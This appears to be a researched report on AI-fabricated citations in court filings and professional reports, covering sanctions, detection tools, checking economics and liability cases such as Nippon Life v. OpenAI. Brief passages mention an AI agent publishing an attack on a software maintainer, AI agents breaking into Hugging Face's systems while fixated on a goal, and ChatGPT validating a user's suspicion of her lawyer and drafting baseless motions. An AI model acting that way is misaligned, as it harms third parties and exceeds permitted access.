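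Similar reports have appeared since. Paoli's *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (2025) describes a health-care study for a Canadian province that credited several fake papers to real researchers. In June 2026 KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after the detection company GPTZero examined its 45 citations (Sherman, *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*, 2026). Two months later TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* described several PwC reports with the same problem. Firms publish reports like KPMG's largely to advertise their expertise, so no client can ask for a refund and the penalty is mainly embarrassment.

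### Journalists, freelancers and suppliers

In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* carried a supplement with a summer reading list of fifteen books. Ten did not exist, although the list credited them to real authors such as Isabel Allende. Readers spotted the fakes. A freelancer had compiled the list with AI without checking it, and King Features, which sells ready-made content to newspapers, had supplied it to the papers.

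King Features stopped working with the freelancer. The *Sun-Times* said its newsroom had neither written nor approved the supplement, removed it from the digital edition, and promised to label outside material more clearly. The freelancer suffered the most, though both the supplier and the newspapers could have found the problem by searching for a few titles and seem to have assumed that somebody else had checked.

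Staff reporters can also lose their jobs. In February 2026 the technology site *Ars Technica* retracted an article about an AI agent that had published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular programming library. The article included invented quotations attributed to Shambaugh, who noticed them himself. The reporter apologised and said that he had been ill and had used AI tools to extract quotations from Shambaugh's blog. By early March he no longer worked at the site.

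These consequences depend on an employer that cares about its reputation. News-USA Today quoted nonexistent experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation. According to Techdirt, the foundation had already complained about a wave of such quotations in September 2025, but it could only tell readers that they were false.

### Medicine, accounting and engineering

Doctors, accountants and engineers need licences for much of their work, so a regulator could in principle discipline them for an AI fabrication. Few, if any, such cases are publicly known. The closest example in accounting is a milder case from late 2024, in which a New York judge criticised an expert witness for using Microsoft's Copilot to cross-check a damages estimate in a dispute over a trust's rental property in the Bahamas. The accountants' association AICPA & CIMA responded with guidance for its members in an article titled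 *Expert witness used Copilot to cross-check calculations, irking judge* (2025).

One likely reason is that most known fabrications by accounting firms were in consulting reports, which nobody needs a licence to write, whereas auditing a company's accounts is regulated. Secrecy probably matters too. A lawyer's brief is usually public and the opposing side looks for mistakes in it, but an invented reference in a patient's file or an engineer's internal report may never reach anyone with a reason to check it. Some cases may also still be under way.

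### Regulators compared with clients and employers

A client or employer can act much faster than a regulator and needs less proof. King Features dropped its freelancer within days, and Judge van Keulen struck part of Chen's declaration ten days after the hearing, while Ohio took about a year and a half to suspend Arleesha Wilson. But a suspension stops a lawyer from taking any client in the state, whereas a freelancer dropped by one customer can write for another, who may never hear why.

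No regulator licenses people as expert witnesses, but if a court excludes an expert's testimony, the ruling is public and opposing lawyers can raise it in the expert's next case. Plagiarism Today's author, who also works as an expert witness, thinks an episode like the one in the 3M trial often ends an expert witness's career.

Large consulting firms face less risk, because a complaint from one department need not affect a firm's other contracts with that department or with others. Australia has proposed a register that would warn government buyers about suppliers with confirmed serious failures. As drafted, it would cover only digital contracts that are strategically significant or worth more than A$4 million, about nine times the value of Deloitte's welfare review.

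## Have sanctions made fabrications rarer?

Nobody can yet show that sanctions have made fabrications rarer. The number of court decisions about them rose steeply in 2025 and seems to have started falling in 2026, but courts do not know how many AI-written filings they receive or how many fabrications they miss. Damien Charlotin, who keeps the main count, attributes the fall mostly to better AI models. Better models also make penalties less of a deterrent, because a lawyer who expects no fabrications has little reason to look for them. Making fabrications easier to check for looks more promising than raising fines.

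### What Charlotin's database counts

Charlotin started the database in April 2025, when he was teaching the limits of language models and found little data on hallucinations in court (Robert 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He finds cases through tips, targeted searches and automated extraction. He includes a decision if the court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on hallucinated material. With some exceptions, an opponent's accusation is not enough.

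Like the rest of the public record, the database leaves out fakes that no court wrote about. It may also include a few that didn't come from AI. In 2023 an Australian appeal court said a self-represented man was "perhaps" helped by a program like ChatGPT, and Charlotin lists the AI tool in that case as "Implied". Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. The vendor Vaquill AI reports that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed on 10 October 2026 were American.

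The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* put the total at 129 in May 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put it at 712 that December. According to Robert, it had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026. Dividing each increase by the number of days between counts gives a rough daily growth rate.

| Date | Cases listed | Added per day since the previous date |
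|---|---|---|
| Late May 2025 | 129 | |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.7 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

Charlotin's database lists 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Part of that fall may come from delays in finding cases. Demir reports that the database listed 2,203 cases in October 2026, with 1,264 from 2026 and the other 939 from earlier years. It had held only 712 at the end of 2025, so Charlotin found about a quarter of the older cases after that year ended. If he eventually adds a similar share to the third quarter of 2026, its count will exceed the first quarter's current 462.

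This delay affects the daily rate less, and that rate has also dropped since October. But it depends on how much time one researcher, Charlotin, can spend adding cases. In December 2025, when he was adding five or six a day, he told Bloomberg Law that it was "really starting to feel a bit too much". Courts also take months to rule, so many of the decisions from 2026 concern briefs that lawyers filed in 2025.

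### Who files invented cases

The most detailed study of the lawyers involved is *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, by Pfefferkorn of Stanford University. It covers 114 American cases from the database, dating from June 2023 to October 2025, in which AI caused or probably caused errors in a lawyer's filing. Of the 129 firms and offices involved, 50.4% were lawyers practising alone, 39.5% had between two and 25 lawyers, and only two firms had more than 1,000.

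Most American law firms are small, so small firms would dominate the list even if they were no more careless than large ones. Showing that they are more careless would require data on how much litigation firms of each size handle. Still, a lawyer working alone may well be at greater risk, because nobody else reads the brief before it goes to court, and a small firm, like Steven Schwartz's in *Mata*, may not pay for a full research database.

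The lawyers represented plaintiffs in 56% of the cases and defendants in 31%. Only 34 decisions named the AI tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of these, and AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) likewise reports that the people caught had mostly used chatbots. Westlaw's AI tools appeared in six of the 34, so using a specialist legal product does not remove the risk.

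Pfefferkorn excluded people without a lawyer, but the same download contained 160 American cases involving them, or 58% of the combined total. Hicks reports that more than 800 cases worldwide involve licensed lawyers. In Britain, Lee classified 64% of 100 entries in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) as involving self-represented litigants and 18% as involving lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee, a barrister, warns that such shares do not show which group makes more errors. Judges may look harder at court filings from people without legal training.

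### Why the count does not settle the question

The number of cases in a database like Charlotin's is roughly the product of three quantities:

cases counted = AI-assisted filings × share containing a fabrication × share that a court notices and writes about

Sanctions are meant to reduce the share of AI-assisted filings that contain a fabrication. If the number of these filings doubles and courts become one and a half times as likely to notice a fake, the number of fabrications caught will triple even if filers are as careful as before. If the number caught only doubles, the share of filings with a fabrication has fallen by a third.

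Use and detection have both probably risen. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms between terms) said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Daily Journal's *Courts ordered to police AI without a budget* (2026) reports that California judges are checking cited authorities more aggressively. Opponents also have more reason to report fabrications, because they have learned that they can ask for their costs. Bloomberg Law reports that an Illinois court ordered a law firm and one of its partners to pay a combined $59,500 to the firm that had found their fabrications.

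The number of fabrication cases could have grown even while most lawyers became more careful. Judge Manasco, who removed three lawyers from an Alabama case, was therefore too quick to conclude that fines do not work because new cases kept appearing.

LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* compares about 955 known American cases of AI hallucinations with some 40 million lawsuits filed since January 2023, or one known case in about 41,000 lawsuits. This ratio is a poor estimate of the error rate, because many of those lawsuits probably never produced an AI-assisted brief, and the 955 include only the errors somebody caught. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that even a rise in AI-written filings is hard to prove in state courts.

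A random audit would give a much better answer. Researchers could sample briefs each quarter and check every citation, much as Zhao and colleagues did with the reference lists of research papers. Nobody seems to have done this for court filings, perhaps because reading many American filings requires paying a fee for each page.

A falling count is more informative than a rising one. If use and detection kept growing in 2026 while the number of cases fell, the share of filings with a fabrication must have fallen. But this could be because lawyers check more or because the tools produce fewer fabrications. Charlotin told Robert that hallucinations are mostly a technical issue, and he does not think there are "that many cases, all things considered". He sells a citation checker, so if anything he has a commercial interest in exaggerating the problem.

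Comparing lawyers with self-represented litigants could help to separate the two explanations. Both groups use much the same models, but lawyers face heavier penalties, so an effective deterrent should reduce the lawyers' share of cases. Liu and colleagues do find that the share from self-represented litigants has risen every year. That fits the idea that sanctions restrain lawyers, but it would also happen if people without lawyers were simply taking up AI faster. The number of lawyers' cases was itself still growing in the spring of 2026, according to Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*

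### When it pays to check a draft

A simple calculation shows what a sanction has to do. Let c be the cost of checking a draft, q the chance that the draft contains a fabrication, p the chance that somebody catches it after filing, and S the penalty. A lawyer who cares only about money will check if

c < q × p × S

If a draft has a 20% chance of containing a fake, a fake has a 50% chance of being caught, and the penalty is $5,000, as in *Mata*, then the expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $500. Three hours of checking at $300 an hour would cost $900, so skipping the check is cheaper.

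A 20% chance that a draft contains a fake citation is plausible. Liu and colleagues gave eight successive ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. The best model, from mid-2024, got 1.23% of its citations wrong: either the case did not exist, or the name and the reference belonged to different cases. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, got 6.57% wrong. If errors were independent, a draft with ten citations would have a 12% chance of containing at least one wrong citation at the lower rate and a 49% chance at the higher one. Errors probably cluster in difficult drafts, which would make both figures somewhat lower. But newer models also cite more cases per document, which raises the chance of an error in each draft.

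A lawyer can lose more than the fine. A published order naming the lawyer may drive away clients for years, and a bar referral may follow. In the example, checking is worthwhile once S exceeds $9,000, so another $4,000 of lost business would be enough. If the damage to the lawyer's reputation costs $20,000, S becomes $25,000 and the expected penalty $2,500, well above the cost of checking.

By those figures, most lawyers should already be checking, and most probably are. Those who don't may be misjudging the odds. Schwartz, who thought ChatGPT was a search engine, would have put q close to zero, and a penalty can't deter someone who sees no risk. Others know the risk but are short of time, an excuse Liu and colleagues found in several cases. For a solo lawyer with a brief due that evening, three hours of checking may cost far more than $900.

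People without a lawyer face very different incentives. *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that New York judges have not imposed large fines on non-lawyers who file AI fabrications. These people also have no professional reputation to protect, and checking costs them more, since commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a search. Their strongest incentive to check is the risk of losing the case, but this only works if they know that a chatbot can invent law.

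### Why a better model can lead to less checking

A more accurate model lowers q, the chance that a draft contains a fake, and so lowers the expected penalty. In a hypothetical group of 100 lawyers, each files one brief, and every draft has a 20% chance of containing a fake. Eighty of them would lose $25,000 if caught, so they check their drafts and remove any fakes. The other twenty would lose only $5,000, so they don't check, and on average four of their briefs contain a fake.

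Now a new model cuts the chance of a fake to 5%. The eighty careful lawyers' expected penalty for not checking drops from $2,500 to $625, which is less than the $900 cost of checking, so they stop. All 100 briefs go to court unchecked, and on average five contain a fake, one more than before. The average would fall to one if the chance of a fake dropped to 1%.

Real lawyers will not all stop checking at once, and many check because they regard it as their duty. But the example shows why fabrications in court may decline more slowly than models improve. The remaining fakes may also be harder to recognise. GPT-3.5 mostly cited famous cases, whereas later models cite more obscure ones, which take longer to verify.

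Demir notes that 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database involved a real authority that did not support the point it was cited for. If models invent fewer cases but keep misdescribing real ones, courts will catch a smaller share of the errors, so part of the recent decline in the count could also reflect errors that are harder to spot.

### Heavier penalties or cheaper checks

Judges could respond to a lower q by raising S. Penalties have already grown. A New York magistrate judge put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000 in April 2025, and by December an Oregon federal court had fined a lawyer $15,500. Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Law that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers' attention. The formula shows how quickly the necessary penalty grows as q falls, and how much smaller it can be if checking is cheap. The table assumes a 50% chance of being caught and compares three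 hours of a lawyer's time with a $30 automated check.

| Chance of a fake in the draft | Penalty needed if checking costs $900 | Penalty needed if checking costs $30 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $9,000 | $300 |
| 5% | $36,000 | $1,200 |
| 1% | $180,000 | $6,000 |

No court is likely to fine a lawyer $180,000 for one invented case, and Rule 11 limits a penalty to what deterrence requires. If a draft had a 1% chance of containing a fake, checking by hand would also be a poor use of money, because lawyers would spend $90,000 for every draft in which they found one. That is more than even the large Illinois award. With a $30 check, they would spend $3,000.

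Liu and colleagues worry that large fines would scare people who cannot verify citations into giving up AI altogether, while wealthier opponents keep using it.

In the formula, raising the chance of being caught is as effective as raising the penalty. An order to pay the opponent's costs raises both, because it increases what the careless lawyer loses and pays the other side to look for fakes. A fine paid to the court gives opponents no such incentive, so on this reasoning judges should favour costs over fines where the opponent found the fakes.

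Some judges are already less patient with fabrications because citations are easy to check. In *Dec v. Mullin* (2026), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, reminded lawyers that checking is "easier now than ever" because they can submit a whole brief for checking at once. EDRM's *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient* (2026) discusses this case alongside an Oregon appeals ruling from April 2026, *Williams v. Honl*. The Oregon court thought citation checking important but observed that it doesn't take a law degree. Clients pay a lawyer to think about whether the argument is right.

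### How well software finds fabrications

Readers can already check for free whether a cited case exists. The Free Law Project, a non-profit organisation, runs a lookup on its CourtListener site that finds a case from its citation. Its service for software developers compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its collection. BriefCatch RealityCheck, a commercial product described by the ABA Journal, works inside Microsoft Word and also looks for altered quotations and misdescribed rulings.

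The planted-error test by Liu and colleagues also gives an idea of how far to trust an AI checker overall. Its 1,000 excerpts, half with planted errors, came from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers added 300 statements by language models about what a case decided, most of them wrong, and tested AI models on 390 of the 1,300 items.

With access to legal databases and web search, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, compared with 58.2% when it had no tools. But only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were actually wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Opus 4.8, was more selective. It found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were right. A common way to combine the two measures is the F1 score:

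F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of errors found. GPT-5 scored 55.0% and Claude Code 68.8%.

Claude Code scored higher, but GPT-5 would suit some users better. A lawyer checking a draft loses a few minutes to a false alarm but may be sanctioned for missing a fake, so GPT-5's thoroughness matters more than its extra false alarms. A court clerk who screens hundreds of briefs would prefer Claude Code because it raises fewer false alarms. In either job, a larger share of the flags would be false than in the test, because about a quarter of the test's citations contained an error and far fewer do in a typical brief. Newer models would probably do better.

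Many of the false alarms came from gaps in the free databases. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them, apparently treating a missing record as proof of a fake. GPT-5 looked for other evidence and wrongly flagged 25.0%. But it was slow, averaging about 15 steps per excerpt and reaching its 30-step limit on almost a third of them, and a full brief can contain hundreds of citations. The AI checkers also found more than ten typing errors that the authors had missed.

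Canada has dealt with much of the access problem by putting judgments from all its courts in one free database, CanLII, so a Canadian tribunal could say that verifying a case takes only "a simple search on CanLII". American courts cannot assume that people who represent themselves can check cases so easily. Free access to American case law would make checking easier for these filers, whom penalties hardly affect.

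Checking whether a real case supports the argument is harder, though it has become much cheaper. Demir tested small "decision models", which choose between fixed options and give a probability for each, on a multiple-choice test about what cited cases had decided. The best one answered 88.1% correctly, against 88.2% for the strongest conventional model tested, at a fifty-fifth of the cost. But when Demir removed the right answer and offered "none of these", even the most cautious decision model chose a wrong ruling 30% of the time. Accepting an answer only when models of both kinds agreed halved the number of wrong citations, but a lawyer would still have to read the cases on which they disagreed.

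### Screening filings at the courthouse

Courts do not yet seem to screen the citations in incoming briefs routinely, unlike the *Science* journals, which screen the references in papers. eCourtDate sells software that flags citations it cannot verify and passes them to court staff, but the company does not name any court that uses it. The software rejects nothing automatically, which is sensible while some genuine cases are missing from the databases.

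National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could* proposes a stricter system. Filers would attach the text of every case they cite, and the court's filing software would reject a brief if any case was missing. In *Mata*, however, lawyers who were ordered to provide copies of cases submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written. This contradicts the article's claim that an invented case could never pass because it would have no text to attach.

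Another proposal in the National Law Review avoids this weakness by requiring each citation to link to a recognised legal database or official site. The filer would have to find the case there, and the judge could open it with one click. A link is easy to add if the case is free online. If it isn't, a self-represented litigant might need a subscription, so a court that adopted the rule would have to let people submit a copy instead and have its staff look up the case.

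## Who pays when someone relies on a fabrication, the user or the maker of the tool?

The user almost always pays. Courts hold whoever signs a filing responsible for its citations, even if they came from a product sold for legal research, and developers tell users in their terms not to rely on the output as professional advice. A business that provides a chatbot to its customers may have to compensate them for the chatbot's errors. One of the first attempts to make a developer pay for AI-written court filings is *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, which an insurer filed in Chicago in March 2026. By October, the judge had not decided whether the case could go ahead.

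### Why the user pays by default

In *Hill v. Workday* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the duty to check a court paper is "nondelegable to other attorneys or to technology". A lawyer may let a colleague or a program do the research but is still responsible for the result. The judge applied this to any source of law, including generative AI, treatises and traditional research tools such as Westlaw.

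Anthony Hill was suing his former employer, Workday. In July 2025, his side's part of a joint letter about evidence cited a nonexistent case and misrepresented a real one, partly because of AI. The judge first sanctioned Katherine Cervantes, who had signed the letter. The letter also named Lenden Webb, the lawyer responsible for supervising her. Webb missed the hearing and ignored an order to explain himself until the judge threatened him with further penalties. The judge sanctioned him too in April 2026. This is probably the San Francisco case with the $1,001 penalty, in which Mealey's reported that the lawyer also had to circulate the ruling within his firm.

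The maker of the software faced no penalty, because a judge's power to sanction mainly covers the people who take part in a case. The judge in *Hill* requires anyone who uses AI to keep enough records, such as their prompts, to show that they followed the court's rules. A lawyer who wanted to recover money from the maker would need the same records to prove what the tool had produced.

People without a lawyer also sign their filings. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the Seventh Circuit suspected a self-represented man of citing hallucinated cases but chose not to sanction him. The court said that such litigants must still "shoulder responsibility" for the accuracy of what they file.

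The contract may also prevent or limit a user's recovery of losses from the developer. OpenAI says ChatGPT's users agree not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. Its usage policies also forbid using ChatGPT for legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional is involved, as ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports. Software contracts commonly disclaim any promise of accuracy and cap damages, often at around what the customer has paid. Under such a cap, a lawyer with a $5,000 sanction and a cheap monthly subscription would recover very little even after winning.

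Disclaimers in a developer's terms of use bind only the people who accept those terms. An opposing party in a lawsuit who spends money exposing an invented case has usually not accepted them, so the disclaimer does not directly defeat a claim by that party against the developer. However, the party would still face the difficulty of showing that the developer owed it a duty.

### When the tool was sold for legal research

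Relying on a paid professional research product did not excuse a lawyer in *United States v. Farris* (2026), a criminal appeal from Kentucky, though it would seem a better excuse than trusting a free chatbot. Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer, had drafted his Sixth Circuit briefs with CoCounsel, an AI assistant sold with Westlaw. According to Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs*, the main brief misquoted two real Sixth Circuit decisions and misrepresented what they had decided, and the court itself noticed the errors.

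According to EDRM's *"Hallucinations" by West's CoCounsel?*, Howe explained that he had never used CoCounsel "in this way for a Court of Appeals brief" and did not know the program well. The judges answered that lawyers must be "clear eyed about technology's potential pitfalls". They removed him from the case and denied him payment for his work on the appeal, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026). They also considered whether he had broken Rule 5.3 of the model rules of conduct, which covers supervising assistants who are not lawyers. If CoCounsel counts as an assistant, the lawyer has to supervise it and is responsible for its mistakes.

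The known errors in *Farris* all concerned real decisions. A lawyer who sees a familiar case name and a working link may feel less need to read the opinion.

Relying on a professional product did help a lawyer in *Gharavi v. Google*, decided in January 2026 by the same court as *Hill*. A declaration cited a nonexistent Wisconsin criminal case that had come from the research service Bloomberg Law. According to Charlotin, the judge denied a motion for sanctions because the mistake was inadvertent and the conduct was neither reckless nor in bad faith. One wrong citation from an established service is easier to excuse than a whole brief drafted by AI. But the ruling did not make Bloomberg Law pay, so whoever exposed the citation presumably bore the cost of doing so.

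The vendor was not a party in either case, so neither court had to decide whether it should contribute. A lawyer who wanted reimbursement would have to bring a separate claim, and no reported claim of this kind seems to have succeeded. The vendor could rely on its contract and also argue that the court had punished the lawyer's own failure to check. That argument is strong when the lawyer could have looked up the cited case in the same subscription, but it would be weaker if the vendor had advertised that its citations needed no checking.

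Insurance can spread part of the loss. Malpractice cover generally pays compensation that a lawyer owes to clients, but policies commonly exclude fines and sanctions, so the lawyer pays those personally. An insurer can also exclude losses caused by AI. A client who then wins a malpractice claim against a lawyer with little money may never collect the money, and is left with the loss.

### When a business's own chatbot is wrong

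Unlike a lawyer who signs a brief, a customer who asks a company's chatbot a question has not vouched for the answer, and has good reason to think that the company has.

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from February 2024. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. Air Canada didn't offer the discount retroactively and refused his claim, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). The airline then argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay.

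Air Canada's argument would have left Moffatt with nobody to sue, since a chatbot has no money and cannot appear before a tribunal. The decision comes from a provincial small-claims body and does not bind courts elsewhere, but its reasoning is hard to fault, because the airline chose to answer customers through a chatbot, could test it, and knew its own fare rules better than any customer did.

The decision did not settle whether a company in Air Canada's position can recover the money from the chatbot's supplier. That depends on their contract. An airline can negotiate for the supplier to cover such claims, but a lawyer working alone usually has to accept the standard terms.

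PYMNTS reported in July 2026 that courts, regulators and insurers were all leaving businesses to pay for their chatbots' fabrications. Insurers do this by excluding AI errors from their policies. The exclusion hardly matters for a refund like Moffatt's, but the same wrong answer given to thousands of customers could be expensive.

### What Nippon says ChatGPT did

Graciela Dela Torre had disability cover from Nippon Life Insurance Company of America through her employer, Nippon Express USA, a separate company. The insurer ended her benefits in November 2021, and she sued. In January 2024 she accepted a settlement, gave up all claims over the policy, and agreed to have the case permanently dismissed ("with prejudice").

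A year later she wanted to reopen the case, but her lawyer told her she could not. In its complaint, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) alleges that she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT, asked whether he was gaslighting her, and got the answer that he was. She fired her lawyers and had ChatGPT draft a motion to reopen the case on the grounds that they had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. The judge denied the motion in February 2025, because "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

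According to the complaint, Dela Torre followed that first motion with 21 more, a subpoena, and eight notices and statements. She also started a second lawsuit against two other companies and added Nippon to it in March 2025. In that lawsuit, the insurer counts 44 motions and similar papers, plus 14 requests for the court to accept certain facts as beyond dispute. One document appears in both counts, so the total for the two lawsuits is close to 90. In one motion, she demanded proof that Nippon's lawyer, Justin Wax Jacobs, had really been injured in an accident, after the judge had given him extra time. Wax Jacobs is one of the two lawyers on the complaint against OpenAI.

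One of the filings cited "Carr v. Gateway, Inc., 944 F.Supp.2d 602" as a decision refusing to enforce an arbitration clause. Nippon looked up the cited pages and found a case about overtime pay and another about workplace discrimination. It then asked ChatGPT about *Carr v. Gateway*, and ChatGPT produced a summary of the case with the same volume, page and year.

Nippon attributes the filings to ChatGPT partly because of their style, including a scales-of-justice symbol that also appears in ChatGPT's answers. Dela Torre had described ChatGPT to the court as a tool for people representing themselves. In its complaint, Nippon says its legal costs were about $300,000.

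Very little of that sum can have come from the *Carr* citation, because the complaint identifies only one invented case and Nippon spent the money mainly on answering dozens of motions it considers baseless. The lawsuit therefore tests who pays for bad legal help in general. But if OpenAI had to pay for these filings, any developer would struggle to argue that it owes nothing for an invented case that an opponent had to expose.

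### Can OpenAI be liable without intending anything?

Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the court process, and practising law without a licence. It wants $300,000 in compensation, $10 million in punitive damages, and orders stopping OpenAI from helping Dela Torre and practising law in Illinois.

To prove interference under Illinois law, Nippon must show that OpenAI knew of the settlement and intentionally and unjustifiably induced Dela Torre to break it. For the claim about the court process, Nippon must show that somebody used the process for an improper purpose, which it says was revenge, and that OpenAI knowingly helped.

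OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) quotes OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT predicts likely sequences of words and cannot have the knowledge or intent that these claims require. According to RTÉ, OpenAI also said that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that the judge in her own cases could deal with any bad arguments she made.

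Nippon replied that it was suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a manufacturer is responsible for its tool. It said that OpenAI had shown its intent through the way it trained the model, and had known about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations. Nippon also cited OpenAI's account of another incident, in which AI agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. OpenAI had described those agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal and as knowing certain facts, which Nippon contrasted with OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a predictor of words.

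Kalish thinks OpenAI is being inconsistent by praising ChatGPT as a legal aid and then denying that it can give legal advice. The criticism has some merit. OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT "advances access to justice", but self-represented litigants who use it for advice seem to be breaking OpenAI's usage policies because no licensed professional is involved.

However, the inconsistency does not prove intent. Nippon is right that a company can intend things even if its product cannot, but it has to connect OpenAI's intent to this settlement. OpenAI's staff may never have read Dela Torre's chats. If the company knew a fact whenever someone typed it into ChatGPT, it would "know" about every contract any user had mentioned. Daily Journal's *Who's liable when ChatGPT gives bad legal advice* also describes this part of the case as doubtful unless a court finds that OpenAI meant users like Dela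 Torre to rely on ChatGPT for legal work.

The complaint tries to fill the gap by citing *MDY Industries v. Blizzard*, a 2010 Ninth Circuit decision, for the rule that a programmer can be liable for knowingly designing and supporting software meant for unlawful conduct. That description fits ChatGPT poorly, because people use it for many lawful tasks, including asking a judge to reopen a settled case, which is lawful even when the request has no hope of success.

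Nippon's point about manufacturers would suit a product liability claim better, because that does not require proof that the maker intended harm. In Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, Eran Kahana argues that Nippon should have brought such a claim, since OpenAI could have built ChatGPT to refuse to draw legal conclusions about a particular user's case. On this view, a disclaimer would not be a defence, because a manufacturer cannot excuse an unreasonably dangerous design by warning people not to rely on it. Kahana accepts that no court had yet applied this reasoning to a generative AI system giving legal help.

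OpenAI can present its ban on legal advice as a warning to users, while Nippon presents it as evidence that the company knew how people were using ChatGPT and had allowed it until then. In its complaint, Nippon dates the ban to 29 October 2025, months after Dela Torre began filing, but Stanford Law School dates it a year earlier. If the earlier date is right, she was already breaking the rules when she drafted her first motion, and OpenAI had apparently done little to enforce them.

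### Is a chatbot's help unlicensed practice of law?

The licensing claim depends less on intent. Illinois courts have defined the practice of law to include preparing court papers and giving "all advice to clients" about legal matters. Kalish points out that if a friend without a licence had given Dela Torre the same help, this would be an easy case. Unlicensed helpers may not do legal work for people who represent themselves.

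Nippon chose an awkward statute. Illinois has a 1917 act that bans corporations from providing legal services, which Kalish considers the obvious fit for a company with a chatbot. The insurer relied instead on an older act under which "no person" may practise law without a licence. OpenAI could therefore answer that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill. That answer is less convincing if the "person" is OpenAI itself, since the law often treats companies as persons.

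One argument for applying the licensing rules is that they protect people from bad legal advice. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court said that the state's rule protected clients from the "ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Confident, wrong advice from software can mislead a litigant just as easily. Human lawyers also owe duties that ChatGPT does not, and they can lose their licences or face negligence suits from clients. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* adds that opponents have to pay to answer baseless filings.

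Users may also lose confidentiality. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York held that a criminal defendant's documents from the consumer version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, were not protected from disclosure. One reason was that Claude is not a licensed professional with duties to a client. On the same day, a judge in Michigan protected a self-represented woman's ChatGPT materials as preparation for her own case. Kahana reconciles the two rulings with a distinction that few chatbot users are likely to know: the woman was acting as her own lawyer, whereas the defendant in New York had a lawyer and had not used Claude on that lawyer's instructions.

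The argument against holding the maker liable starts with people who cannot afford a lawyer. Pierga reports that self-represented litigants brought half of the new cases in federal appeals courts in 2025. Two studies that Kalish cites detected AI writing in more than 18% of self-represented litigants' filings. If a court barred ChatGPT from giving legal help in Illinois, many of these people would have only a search engine or a form book instead. Even Kahana, who thinks OpenAI should be liable, finds it ironic that an insurer with its own lawyers is suing over the only legal help Dela Torre could easily get.

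Lawyers objected to cheaper legal help before AI. In *When technology & regulation clash*, Markovich and Friedman trace disputes over unlicensed practice from self-help books to the document service LegalZoom and then to AI. In *The legal profession cannot litigate its way out of technological change*, Jack Rives, a former executive director of the American Bar Association, warns against treating the OpenAI case as a decision on whether technology belongs in the legal system. Thomson Reuters has published an argument that consumer protection and product liability laws are already sufficient. The company sells the AI legal tool CoCounsel, so it has an interest in keeping such products free of licensing rules.

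Cheap drafting does not guarantee the user a better result. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that AI could make legal documents abundant while good outcomes stay expensive, unless the profession changes its rules. Dela Torre's case is consistent with that argument. According to Nippon, she filed dozens of documents and lost the motion that mattered most.

The licensing rules are a poor remedy for fabrications because they govern who may give legal advice, not whether the advice is correct. An order against unlicensed practice would stop ChatGPT from inventing *Carr v. Gateway*, but it would also stop it from explaining a deadline accurately. The order would not apply to a licensed lawyer whose brief cites an invented case. A duty to check that cited cases exist before showing them to a user would address false citations without restricting accurate help.

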